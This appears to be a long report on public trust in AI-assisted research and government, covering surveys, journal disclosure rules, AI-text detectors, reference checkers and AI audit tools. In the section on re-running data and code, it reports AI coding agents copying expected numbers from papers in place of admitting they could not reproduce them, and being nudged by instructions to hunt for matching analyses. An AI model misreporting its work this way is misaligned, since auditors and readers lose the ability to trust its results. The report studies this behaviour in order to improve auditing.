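Support fell most among scientifically literate, politically liberal, younger and female respondents. This counts against the idea that people object to AI in research because they don't understand science. But scientifically literate people probably support research more strongly to begin with, so their support has further to fall. In the American survey by Eom and colleagues, 62% of those who gave science the most authority supported federal funding for research involving AI, compared with 32% of those who gave it the least. Overall support was 47%, close to the British figure, and was also lower among women and the youngest adults.

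The British respondents were predicting their own reactions, and they may react differently to an actual paper on a disease they have. The headline figures don't distinguish between scientists who use a chatbot to correct their English and those who let it write their conclusions. They also don't show whether people feared errors, thought they would be paying for a machine's work, or simply disliked AI. Most respondents did not say they would trust the science less, so it would be an exaggeration to say that the public rejects AI-assisted research.

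### Governments that use AI

The widest survey on AI in government covers the member countries of the OECD, which are mostly rich democracies. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (OECD, 2026) reports how confident people surveyed in 2025 were that government agencies would achieve six outcomes when using AI.

| Outcome | Share confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
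| Lower costs | 42% |
| Humans keep oversight and the final decision in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

On average, 35% of people weren't confident about any of the six. The share was above 40% in Britain, Ireland, Norway and Estonia, among others, while people in Korea and Switzerland were noticeably more hopeful. People who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI, but countries with high trust in government were not always more optimistic. Up to a quarter of people gave a neutral answer or didn't know, which is reasonable because the question was about future uses that nobody had described to them.

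Questions about science and government need separate answers, partly because the two surveys found opposite age patterns. In the British survey, younger people reacted more strongly against AI in research than older people did. In the OECD survey, 24% of people under 30 had no confidence in any of the six outcomes, compared with 41% of those aged 50 and over.

Most of this research concerns public services, and much less of it covers AI that advises on policy. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) comes closest, with a survey of 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan about AI in parliament. In both countries, people were more willing to let AI help members of parliament make better decisions than to let it decide in their place. British respondents were especially resistant to handing over decisions.

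### Does human involvement restore trust?

The parliamentary survey suggests that people object less to AI when a human keeps the decision, but it measured opinions about two arrangements, not behaviour. OECD's *AI in Government* reports that the Ontario Securities Commission, a Canadian financial regulator, tested how people respond to investment advice. Participants were most likely to follow advice from a human adviser using AI, and showed no clear preference between advice from a human alone and from AI alone. If people respond to policy advice in the same way, an official can use AI openly without necessarily losing the public's confidence.

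People may also view a specific tool more favourably once they have examined it. Nesta, a British innovation charity, ran workshops on Magic Notes, software that writes transcripts and meeting summaries for social workers, who stay in charge when they use it. According to Think Digital Partners' *Public trust in AI for public services remains low survey warns* (2025), 74% of participants thought after discussion that the benefits outweighed the risks. However, only 13% had been satisfied with existing social care, so they may have welcomed any improvement.

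Pickering and colleagues cite a 2023 British experiment by Horvath and colleagues, in which people preferred AI services that were accurate and transparent and offered an accessible way to appeal. Support fell when private companies were involved.

A promise of human oversight reassures people only if they believe it. In the OECD survey, 37% of people expected humans to keep the final say and 36% doubted it. Human oversight can also reassure people more than it protects them, because even experts often miss an AI's mistakes, as radiologists did in the mammogram experiment.

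### When distrust spreads

People who lose trust in a careless AI-assisted report may also lose trust in sound research. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) makes this argument without data. It suggests that if the public learns that AI agents draft and analyse many papers, people may ask whether the named authors understand their own work, and patients and policymakers may start to doubt all research.

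Niszczota and Conway found a small version of this, in which delegating one task to a model lowered trust in the scientist's future projects. The best evidence that lost trust spreads to an institution comes from Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*. They showed 1,198 people in Britain short descriptions of how the state handles tax, welfare and bail decisions. Some read about human officials, others about AI and its benefits, and the rest about AI, its benefits and one risk: that the state would come to depend on AI, that citizens could not effectively challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

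Reading about the benefits alone raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also made people feel they were losing control over government decisions. Adding any of the three risks lowered trust below its level in the human-only version. The share who felt a loss of control rose from 45% in the human-only version to 82% among those who read about dependence. About two-thirds of those who read about a risk wanted the state to use less AI.

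The questions were about trust in "the government", not the AI, so the distrust did spread beyond the AI. But participants answered immediately after reading, so the effect may fade. Nobody read a matching paragraph about the faults of human officials, so part of the drop in trust may be a reaction to any bad news about government.

Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test for science, which would show people a paper with fabricated references and then ask them about unrelated research. National trends can't replace such a test. Times Higher Education's *Public losing trust in scientists, finds major UK poll* reports that 70% of British adults in 2025 thought scientists wanted to make life better for the average person, down from 82% six years earlier. That period includes the Covid pandemic, and the figures don't link the fall to AI.

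### Using chatbots without trusting them

People can also say they distrust AI and rely on it anyway. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports separate results for heavy users, Americans who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month. In June and July 2026, 29% of them expected AI to be bad for the country over the next ten years, and as many expected it to be good. Almost half (49%) expected AI to harm the accuracy of news and information online, while only 19% expected it to help.

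These people aren't necessarily inconsistent, since someone may find a chatbot reliable for her own questions and still worry about other people's fake videos. But people who report low trust in AI in a survey won't necessarily check what it tells them.

The people who rely on AI most may be the least able to judge it. *Below the Surface* (2026) reports that the use of generative AI for information about science roughly doubled between 2023 and 2024. It also cites research by Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari in which people who understood AI less were more likely to change their decisions to match its output, often against experts' stated views.

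Using AI more doesn't seem to make people more accepting of it in government. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv, who hired more than 1,500 workers and randomly assigned them a human manager or an "AI boss". Having an AI boss made little difference to workers' views on AI in government decisions, but factual information about the technology changed those views considerably. Public opinion could therefore shift substantially as people learn more.

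### Real evidence dismissed as AI-made

Once people know that AI can fabricate evidence, anyone embarrassed by real evidence can call it fake. Researchers call the benefit of doing so the "liar's dividend". In September 2025, for example, President Trump said that a video of objects being thrown from a White House window was probably AI, although his staff had indicated it was real. In 2023, Tesla's lawyers argued in a lawsuit over a fatal crash that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes, and the judge rejected the argument.

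*The Liar's Dividend*, by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2024), is the main test of whether politicians can keep support by falsely calling true stories misinformation. In five experiments, more than 15,000 Americans saw reports of real political scandals, followed by a response the researchers had invented for the politician. Politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who didn't. The tactic worked against written reports but mostly failed against video. The experiments predate today's realistic AI video, so the tactic may now work better against video.

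The tactic worked with text, which is how scientific evidence mainly reaches the public. Well-documented cases of officials dismissing genuine research as AI-made are hard to find, but it would be easy to do. Most references that checking software flags as suspicious turn out not to be fabricated, and a minister who disliked a study could publish the flagged references before anyone checked them by hand.

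### When higher trust is a gain

Trying to raise public trust through better communication, as officials and scientists often do, is right only if the work deserves more trust than it gets. Some of the references in the "Make America Healthy Again" report did not exist, so a campaign that raised confidence in the report would have left people worse informed.

Trust can rise without being earned. *Generative AI simplifies science communication, boosts public trust in scientists* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which people found scientists more credible and trustworthy after reading AI-written summaries of their studies than after reading the researchers' own. The AI-written summaries described the same science in simpler terms. If a summary became simpler by leaving out which patients a trial had tested, readers would trust the scientists more even though the summary was less accurate.

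Some public trust may also depend on people not knowing that AI was used. Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs* (2026) reports that researchers found signs of growing AI use in motions put to the British parliament, and that none of the MPs involved had openly disclosed it. Authors who expect to lose trust by admitting AI use have a reason not to disclose it, but the trust they keep this way is not evidence that they checked the work.

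Unearned distrust also does harm. In early 2026, 57% of Americans in the Annenberg survey expected AI to help medical research. If a treatment found with AI passes a proper trial, patients who refuse it because AI was involved will be worse off. People need to be able to tell good AI-assisted work from bad. To measure whether they can, researchers could show them papers that had passed an independent check alongside papers that had failed one, and see whether they trusted the ones that passed.

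## Disclosure: what must be said, who complies and what it does to trust

Most leading journals have responded to AI by asking authors or institutions to disclose whether they used it and how. Disclosure takes little effort and leaves people free to use the tools. But readers have to take the author's word for it, and authors who say they used AI may be trusted less.

### Four forms of disclosure

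| Form | Who provides it | What a reader can learn | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author statement | The author, usually in the methods or acknowledgements | Which tool the author used, and for what | Whether the author checked the output |
| Label | A publisher or platform | That AI produced some or all of the text | Often, which parts, and how much a person changed |
| Machine-readable provenance | The software that creates or edits a file | Where the file came from and what happened to it | Whether the content is true |
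| Contract clause | A supplier, to its client | How the supplier plans to use AI | Anything the client doesn't pass on to the public |

The main standard for machine-readable provenance is C2PA, a voluntary scheme run by an industry coalition. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) describes how it embeds cryptographic metadata in a file so that software can verify the file's origin and later changes. C2PA suits photographs better than reports, because copying a paragraph from a chatbot into a document usually loses the metadata.

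### The current rules

In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics issued guidance that AI can't be an author and that researchers must declare their use of it. Large publishers, including Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley, have their own rules. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) classified the policies of 5,114 leading journals as of January 2025. Of these journals, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned authors from using AI, two allowed it without disclosure, and 1,529 had no identifiable policy. By October nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

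Computer science conferences are less consistent. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found disclosure rules at 35 of 65 leading conferences. Twenty-one relied on the policy of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which requires authors to fully disclose any content they created with AI and advises those in doubt to "err on the side of caution". None of the four main societies specifies what details a disclosure statement should contain.

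Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations to disclose when they use AI to generate or alter text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 because the July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but not this one. The Act makes a wide exception for text that has gone through human review or editorial control, if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A ministry might therefore not have to disclose that AI drafted a report if an official had read it, even if the official had checked none of its references.

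The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador changed its contracts after Deloitte delivered a healthcare report with false references. The 2023 contract for that report had no provisions on AI, according to FIPA's *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI*. The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* reports that the province updated its contract templates on 2 December 2025, ten days after the story broke, and its bidding forms on 15 January 2026. Bidders must now declare all intended or potential uses of AI. The province may assess the risks before or after it awards a contract, and may order the supplier to switch off AI functions. Canada's federal procurement department also requires suppliers to disclose AI use in advance, according to Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million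 Deloitte contract despite firm’s AI citation errors*.

The minister responsible for the provincial rules says the government may also audit a supplier's use of AI. That power is probably more useful than the declaration, because Deloitte could have declared that it would use AI to support some citations and still delivered invented ones.

### Detecting AI text

To find out whether authors comply, researchers need to estimate AI use from the text itself. Detectors for single documents are programs trained on samples of human and AI writing to tell the two apart. They give a probability that a text is AI-generated, and the user chooses the cut-off for flagging it.

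Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, ran a commercial detector on 7,251 articles in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open*. They flagged an article if the detector gave a probability above 50% that more than a tenth of the text was AI-generated. In the months before generative AI became popular, 0% to 2.2% of articles were flagged, most likely as false alarms. Only six of the 15 articles whose authors had disclosed using AI in the writing were flagged. The detector may have missed the other nine, or they may have contained too little AI text to count.

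Even a low rate of false alarms matters when most papers are innocent. If b is the share of papers with substantial AI text, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of other papers that it flags by mistake, then

share of flagged papers that really contain AI text = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

If 100 of 1,000 papers contain substantial AI text, and the detector catches 40% of them and wrongly flags 2.2% of the rest, it will flag 40 papers correctly and about 20 by mistake. About one in three flagged authors will therefore be innocent. These figures are pessimistic, since the 2.2% comes from the worst month and the 40% from only 15 papers. The risk of being wrongly flagged is higher for people who learned English as a second language. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) points out that detectors often misclassify their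 writing even when it is competent.

People don't seem to be better than software at identifying AI-generated text. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 33 readers with expertise in machine learning whether abstracts were written by a person, generated by AI, or written by a person and edited by AI. The readers were moderately confident in their guesses, but were no more accurate than chance.

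Researchers can estimate AI use across a large set of papers without accusing any individual author. Cokyasar tracked 31 "marker words" that language models tend to overuse, such as "intricate" and "underscore", in the abstracts of engineering journals. In 2025 these words appeared 55.4 times per 10,000 words, compared with the 27.0 predicted from the trend before ChatGPT. Four equally formal words that models don't overuse became less common than expected, so a general shift towards formal prose is an unlikely explanation. The marker words can't show whether a particular paper used AI, because a third of abstracts already contained at least one before ChatGPT and almost half of later abstracts contained none.

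He and Bu went further and estimated how much of the text was AI-generated. Their kind of method treats a month's papers as a mixture of human and AI writing and finds the share of AI writing that best fits the words observed. For a single word, the idea is

observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × AI frequency

where α is the AI share. If a word appears twice per 10,000 words in human writing, 12 times in AI writing and four times in this month's papers, α is 20%. The real calculation combines many words.

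These estimates can't distinguish an author who had AI correct the grammar from one who had it write the argument. They also go out of date as models and habits change. In Cokyasar's data, the marker words peaked at 58.4 per 10,000 in June 2025 and fell to 51.5 by December, partly because "showcase" and "crucial" became less common. The fall isn't evidence that authors were using AI less, since other words typical of AI text, including "robust" and "paradigm", were still becoming more common.

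### How much AI use authors declare

| Papers | Share declaring AI use | Signs of AI use in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Leading journals, early 2025 | 0.43% | AI share of text about 40 times higher |
| *JAMA Network Open*, January 2022 to March 2025 | 0.2% | 2.7% of articles flagged, rising to 11.3% in the last month |
| Engineering journals, 2025 | 3.7% | Marker words at twice the expected rate |
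| Medical preprints on medRxiv, 2025 | 3.6% | Em dashes increasingly common |
| EMNLP 2025, accepted papers | 40% | Not estimated |
| ICLR 2026, submitted papers | 64% | Not estimated |

The figure for medRxiv comes from *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), which used software to find the declarations. The software missed some and wrongly counted others, but the two errors roughly cancel.

In most of these groups, disclosure is far rarer than AI use appears to be. He and Bu describe their result as about 40 papers with signs of AI for each one that disclosed it. However, their method estimates the share of text that is AI-generated, which the ratio implies is about 17%. If many authors used AI for only part of their text, there would be more than 40 such papers for every disclosure. For *JAMA Network Open*, assuming a 1% false alarm rate, correcting the 11.3% for detector errors gives a true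 share between about 10%, if the detector misses nothing, and 26%, if it catches only 40% of AI papers. The journal has a disclosure policy, but only six of the 195 articles flagged over the whole period had disclosed AI use.

A policy alone seems to achieve little. He and Bu found that AI text increased about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without one. Disclosure rules aren't meant to slow AI use, but they didn't obviously produce disclosure either. Of the 75,172 papers from 2023 onwards that He and Bu searched, 76 disclosed AI use. Two-thirds of those were in journals with policies, which is roughly what one would expect if policies made no difference, since about 70% of all the journals had one. However, some of the policies were very new, and 76 papers are too few to show whether policies increase disclosure.

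Asking each author directly appears to work better. Elsevier asks for a separate declaration in the manuscript, and its journals published 79 of the 98 disclosing articles in Cokyasar's 2025 sample. Without Elsevier, the disclosure rate in engineering falls from 3.7% to 1.3%. He and Bu's sample leaned towards open-access papers and so probably included fewer from Elsevier, which would help explain its lower rate. ICLR, a machine learning conference, encouraged authors to include a separate section on AI use, while EMNLP let them use a submission checklist. Researchers in these fields may also use AI more or be less embarrassed about it, so the wording of the request may not be the only reason they disclose it.

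More disclosure doesn't necessarily give readers more useful information. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists to rate, from 1 to 5, how necessary it was to disclose each of 21 uses of AI. Generating synthetic data scored highest, at 4.02, while editing for readability scored below 2.5. Yet 96.5% of the ICLR statements mentioned editing and only 2.1% mentioned synthetic data. Editing is surely much more common, which would explain part of the gap. But 95 submissions contained the same statement word for word, including a promise that the authors took full responsibility, and a detector flagged that statement as AI-generated.

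### What disclosure does to trust

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people judged someone who had or hadn't disclosed using AI. Disclosure lowered trust in all 13. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives figures from the experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Saying that AI had only proofread the work, or that a person had reviewed it, didn't prevent the loss. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use.

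Disclosure also reduced trust among people with favourable views of technology, though by less. Participants trusted a person using AI even less than an AI doing the same task alone, according to Glessmer (2025), an academic who summarised the paper, so fear of machine error does not fully explain the loss of trust. In later work, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclosed AI use seemed to be doing their job in an unusual way, putting less commitment and less of themselves into it.

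The experiment by Akpinar and colleagues seems to contradict this. Its 69 participants compared three versions of machine learning abstracts: the original, an AI-edited one and one AI wrote from the full paper. Participants who saw labels identifying the versions chose the edited one 55% of the time, while those who saw no labels had no clear favourite. On a scale from −2 to 2, trust in labelled abstracts averaged 0.83 for edited, 0.78 for human and 0.54 for AI-written ones. All three averages were higher than in the unlabelled group, where they ranged from 0.28 to 0.51 and couldn't be distinguished from neutral. The reported tests compare each average with neutral rather than with the other group, so the evidence that labels raised trust is only suggestive.

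In an experiment in China, 433 people rated the credibility of eight AI-written social media posts about health and food, half of them accurate and half false. A red label saying that AI had generated the post appeared at random. The label lowered ratings of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised ratings of false ones. Both sets of ratings moved towards the middle of the scale, so the label may simply have made people less sure of their judgement.

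The results differ partly because people make different assumptions when nobody mentions AI. Students presumably expect a professor to do the grading, so disclosure lowered their trust. Readers of unlabelled abstracts already suspected AI involvement, even in the human-written ones, so a label removed a doubt. The studies also asked people to judge different things. Schilke and Reimann measured trust in a person or organisation, who might seem to be avoiding work, while Akpinar and colleagues measured opinions of a text, which editing can improve. All of Akpinar and colleagues' participants also used language models themselves, although familiarity alone didn't remove the loss of trust in Schilke and Reimann's experiments.

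The amount of detail in a disclosure may also affect trust. Prajod and colleagues had 40 people read news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure, or a detailed account of what AI had done. Only the detailed account lowered trust. Both kinds of disclosure made readers more likely to look up an article's source, especially the detailed kind, and about two-thirds of participants preferred having the detail. If disclosure leads people to check a doubtful claim, some loss of trust may be a benefit.

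Average trust is therefore a poor measure of whether disclosure works. A good disclosure would lower trust in bad work more than in good work. Of these experiments, only the Chinese one compared true claims with false ones, and there the label had the opposite effect. Readers learned from it only that AI had written the post, which applied equally to true and false posts, so it didn't help them tell the two apart.

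### When silence pays

Suppose an author has used AI and cares only about keeping readers' trust. Let D be the trust lost by disclosing, E the trust lost if somebody else exposes the AI use, and x the chance of exposure. Silence pays when

D > x × E

Suppose the author starts with 100 points of trust. Disclosing lowers that by 16 points, as it did for the professor, and exposure would lower it by 40. Staying silent then preserves more trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above 16/40, or 40%. If journals rarely check and the chance is 2%, staying silent loses an average of 0.8 points, compared with 16 for disclosing.

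When the chance of exposure is this small, judging those who get caught more harshly wouldn't be enough to make disclosure the better choice. Even if exposure destroyed all 100 points of trust, the chance of it would have to exceed 16%. But a paper stays online for years, and a 2% chance each year adds up to about 33% over 20 years. Disclosure would then preserve more trust than silence if exposure reduced trust by more than about 48 points, so a 40-point loss would still be too small. Schilke and Reimann warn that the trust penalty for disclosure can encourage concealment and falls on the people who follow the rules.

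A journal could raise x by running every paper through a detector, but it would then accuse some innocent authors, many of them probably not native English speakers. It could add penalties besides lost trust, such as rejecting or retracting papers. It could also require every author to answer a yes-or-no question, as Newfoundland and Labrador requires of its bidders. An author who says nothing under a vague policy can claim to have misunderstood it, but an author who falsely answers "no" is lying. Many people would be unwilling to lie, and lying would probably make E larger.

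Lowering D would remove the need to catch authors who hide their AI use. Where readers already assume that everyone uses AI, D may be close to zero, and authors then lose almost nothing by disclosing, however small the chance of exposure. This might partly explain why so many ICLR authors disclosed. It would also suggest that the incentive to hide AI use is strongest where AI is still unusual or unwelcome, as it may be in public policy.

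### What a disclosure can't show

Even a complete and honest disclosure may not tell readers what they most need to know. In *When disclosure rules are not enough*, Mirończuk (2026) argues that disclosure records how an author used a model but doesn't show that the author has "authorial warrant", the ability to understand, justify and defend a particular claim. For example, an author who discloses "I used a model to suggest citations" may have read all of the suggested papers or none of them. Mirończuk's argument is close to Hardwig's point that a reader needs good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons.

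Mirończuk separates routine delegation, such as formatting, from cognitive delegation, in which the model's output helps determine what a paper claims or how it supports the claim. The same task can be either. Asking a model for a list of possible sources is routine if the author assesses each one and also searches elsewhere, but cognitive if the author lets the list determine which evidence counts. Mirończuk accepts cognitive delegation as long as the author evaluates the result and can defend the claims that depend on it.

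Journals could ask authors to confirm that they followed good practice instead of just listing their tools. Mirończuk admits that a dishonest author could sign such a statement too. A better check is to question authors about their evidence, methods and assumptions without letting them consult a model, as examiners do when a doctoral student defends a thesis. Nobody has tested whether such questioning works for this purpose, and a journal could hardly do it for every paper.

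This is a strong argument against treating disclosure as proof of quality, but disclosure is still useful. *Warrant* concerns what the author understands, while other researchers may need to know what was done. If a model cleaned the data or wrote the analysis code, nobody can properly repeat the study without knowing that. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) cites the ethicists David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, who argue that failing to disclose AI use can distort the scientific record by hiding who did which parts of the work. Disclosure can also protect authors. Mohapatra and Pruthi note that a statement made at submission is evidence of how much an author used AI if a detector later wrongly flags the paper.

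Disclosure rules would be more useful if they focused on uses of AI that can change a paper's conclusions. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest making disclosure compulsory for tasks such as proposing hypotheses and generating synthetic data, and optional for editing. Their categories come from the average opinions of 109 computer scientists, who disagreed widely, so other fields would need their own categories. They would also make disclosure optional for finding literature, which seems a mistake for policy reports, given how many false references have appeared in them.

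If authors named the model, its version and the task in their disclosure statements, researchers could also work out which tools produce the most errors, something the audits of fabricated references couldn't show. If a developer found a fault in a model, journals could find the papers that had relied on it.

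## Audit: checking references, data, proofs and the AI systems themselves

A disclosure statement describes how an author used AI, but doesn't show whether the result is right. To find out, someone has to audit the work by systematically comparing it with outside evidence, such as a library catalogue, the cited papers or the original data. Audits range from easy checks that a cited work exists to strict checks that can show a mathematical theorem is true.

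### Checking that references exist

A reference checker extracts the reference list from a document and splits each entry into title, authors, year, journal and DOI. It then searches for the work in several databases and compares the results with the printed entry. *CheckIfExist* (2026) describes a tool that does this within seconds, using Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. A person should check any entry that doesn't match.

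It is hard to tell a fabricated reference from a real one that the software failed to find. In Zhao and colleagues' audit, a title search failed to match 4.9% of references. Removing news articles and other non-academic sources cut that to 2.33%, and correcting badly extracted titles cut it to 1.54%. Most of the references still unmatched were real. Subtracting the error rate from before ChatGPT gives a good estimate of the fabrication rate across a whole archive, but an editor can't use it to determine whether a particular reference is fabricated.

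### Why most flagged papers may be innocent

Suppose that one paper in 277 has a fabricated reference, as in the Lancet audit, and that a tool catches 90% of these papers but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of 27,700 papers, 100 would have a fabricated reference, and the tool would flag 90 of them. It would also flag 276 of the other 27,600. Only 90 of the 366 flagged papers, about a quarter, would have a fabricated reference.

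The share of flagged papers that actually contain a fabricated reference depends heavily on how common such papers are. At the leading computational linguistics conferences, 2.6% of papers in 2025 had a confirmed fabricated reference. At that rate, about 70% of the papers that the same tool flagged there would contain one.

A false alarm rate of 1% per paper is also very hard to achieve. A biomedical paper has about 40 references, so a tool that wrongly flags 1% of real references will flag about a third of papers whose references are all real (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33%). In the first example, only about 1% of flagged papers would then contain a fake reference. To keep false alarms to 1% of papers, the tool could wrongly flag only about one in 4,000 real references.

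Existing tools for checking references are far from reliable. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers on a mixture of real and fabricated references. Twelve language models working from memory wrongly flagged between 5% and 70% of the real ones, depending on the model. If 2% of references were fabricated, only about one in six flags from the most precise model would be correct, and that model missed more than half of the fabrications.

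Letting GPT-5.1 search databases raised the share of fabricated references it caught from 84% to 97%, but also raised the share of real references it wrongly flagged from 41% to 48%. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, even though no database lists everything. A two-stage design, in which ordinary software settled the clear cases and passed only the uncertain ones to a model, caught 99% of fabrications and wrongly flagged about 4% of real references. Kim and colleagues developed that software alongside the test, so they treat this result as a best case.

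Badalova and Mayr tried five available tools on 104 references from three documents. Thirty-three of the references had errors, ranging from a false title to an incorrect DOI.

| Tool | Faulty references caught, of 33 | Sound references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

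On its own, the share of fabrications a tool catches is a poor guide to its accuracy. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports a tool that flagged 94 of 100 known fabrications, but the test included no genuine references, so a tool that flagged everything would have scored 100.

Conferences have responded by having people check the flags. The machine learning conference ICLR (2026) found that its software had a significant false alarm rate. For example, it flagged a real paper because the authors had translated its title into English. At least three people examined each flagged paper before the organisers rejected any, and authors could appeal. At the linguistics conference ACL (2026), experts confirmed every missing reference before the organisers rejected more than 100 already accepted papers. These checks take time, but without them a conference would punish many innocent authors.

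### Checking that a source supports the claim

A real reference may still be irrelevant to the sentence it follows, so some programs now compare the sentence with the cited paper. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) gives a language model the claim and the paper's abstract, and fetches passages from the full text only if the abstract isn't enough to judge the claim. This saves time, but a program that stops at the abstract can miss a warning in the full text, like the one in the first bixonimania preprint.

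These programs disagree about which citations are bad. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) ran five of them on the same AI-written answers, and the share of citations that failed ranged from about 3% to about 18%. If two of the programs each flagged 100 citations, only about 27 to 30 would typically appear on both lists.

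Much of the difference comes from how strict each program is. On claims that people had already labelled, the most lenient program accepted 90% of the supported claims but also 46% of the unsupported ones. The strictest rejected 97% of the unsupported claims but also three-quarters of the supported ones. A statement such as "5% of this tool's citations are unsupported" therefore means little unless it names the program that did the checking.

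Goo and colleagues propose using human judgements to set the cut-off. Suppose people have identified 99 unsupported citations, and a program scores how well each source seems to support its claim. To catch at least 90% of unsupported citations, an auditor finds the 90th lowest of those scores and flags every new citation that scores the same or lower. If new unsupported citations resemble the old ones, each new one is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the 99 old scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being flagged.

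The guarantee covers only missed errors, so the auditor may still face many false alarms. It also fails if the new errors are harder to spot than the ones people labelled. A department that wanted to use this method on chemical safety reports would need its own labelled examples from such reports.

### AI tools that look for mistakes

AI can also search a paper's reasoning and arithmetic for mistakes. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker built on GPT-5 on 2,500 published AI papers. One copy of the model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated table entries, and a second copy removed false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper.

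The researchers examined 316 of the flags and confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. Most were minor, but the researchers judged that 86 might change a result or mislead readers. The checker was far more precise than the reference checkers, partly because ordinary mistakes are much more common than fabricated references. The 316 flags also came from papers in which the checker had reported something serious, so its precision on other papers could differ.

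The checker found 60% of the 90 mistakes that the researchers planted in copies of their own papers. At that rate, it would find all five mistakes in a paper only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), assuming it misses each one independently. A report that passes such a check may still contain serious errors.

Newer models have probably improved on this. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested whether several models and two commercial tools could find them. The best model, GPT-5.5, found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The models missed different errors often enough that a second or third model was worth using, even though models make many of the same mistakes when they answer questions.

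All seven errors that no system found were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, and none of the systems flagged its absence. This is worrying because omissions are also what make an AI summary broader than the study it describes.

The models cost at most about $0.40 per paper, while one of the commercial tools cost about $50. But the time people spend reading the output is a bigger burden than the price. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers. That is about 51 per paper, of which about seven identified a planted error. Some of the others may have been right, since the original papers had faults of their own, but Litvak didn't measure how many were false alarms.

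### Re-running the data and code

If researchers publish their data and code, an auditor can rerun the code and check whether it produces the published numbers. This used to take a skilled person hours or days per paper. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) had two AI agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, attempt it for 54 papers with 221 results to check.

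Claude Code got 93.4% of the results right, and every result right in 78% of the papers. The figures for Codex were 62.1% and 35.8%. It often failed because it couldn't fix missing software packages or file paths that worked only on the original author's computer. The researchers had chosen results that they could reproduce, plus ten that were impossible to reproduce because data or code was missing. The percentages therefore measure how well the agents do the job, not how much of social science is reproducible.

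Claude Code and Codex both recognised all ten impossible cases when they had only the data and code. When they could also read the published paper, Claude Code's score on these cases fell to 63% and Codex's to 90%, because they tended to copy the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that they couldn't calculate it. Alizadeh and colleagues also found that a subtly worded instruction could push the agents to look for an analysis that matched the published result. An auditor should therefore withhold the paper until the agent has reported its own numbers.

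When an agent reruns a study's analysis and gets the same numbers, this shows that the result follows from the data and code, but not that the data are genuine or that the analysis suits the question. For example, if a laboratory had mislabelled its water samples, the agent would reproduce the same incorrect safe limit.

### What a computer-checked proof establishes

Mathematics allows a much stricter check. In a computer-checked proof, a person or an AI writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the argument in a formal language such as Lean. A program then tests whether each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. The test is the same whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

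The best-known example concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could develop a singularity, a point where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced that the company's AI agents had proved that this can happen. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it.

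OpenAI published the Lean files for its Navier-Stokes proof, so anyone can check it without trusting the company (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*). Such assurance was rare until recently because formal proofs were extremely tedious to write (Cook, 2026, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*). AI systems now often supply a formal proof along with an ordinary one.

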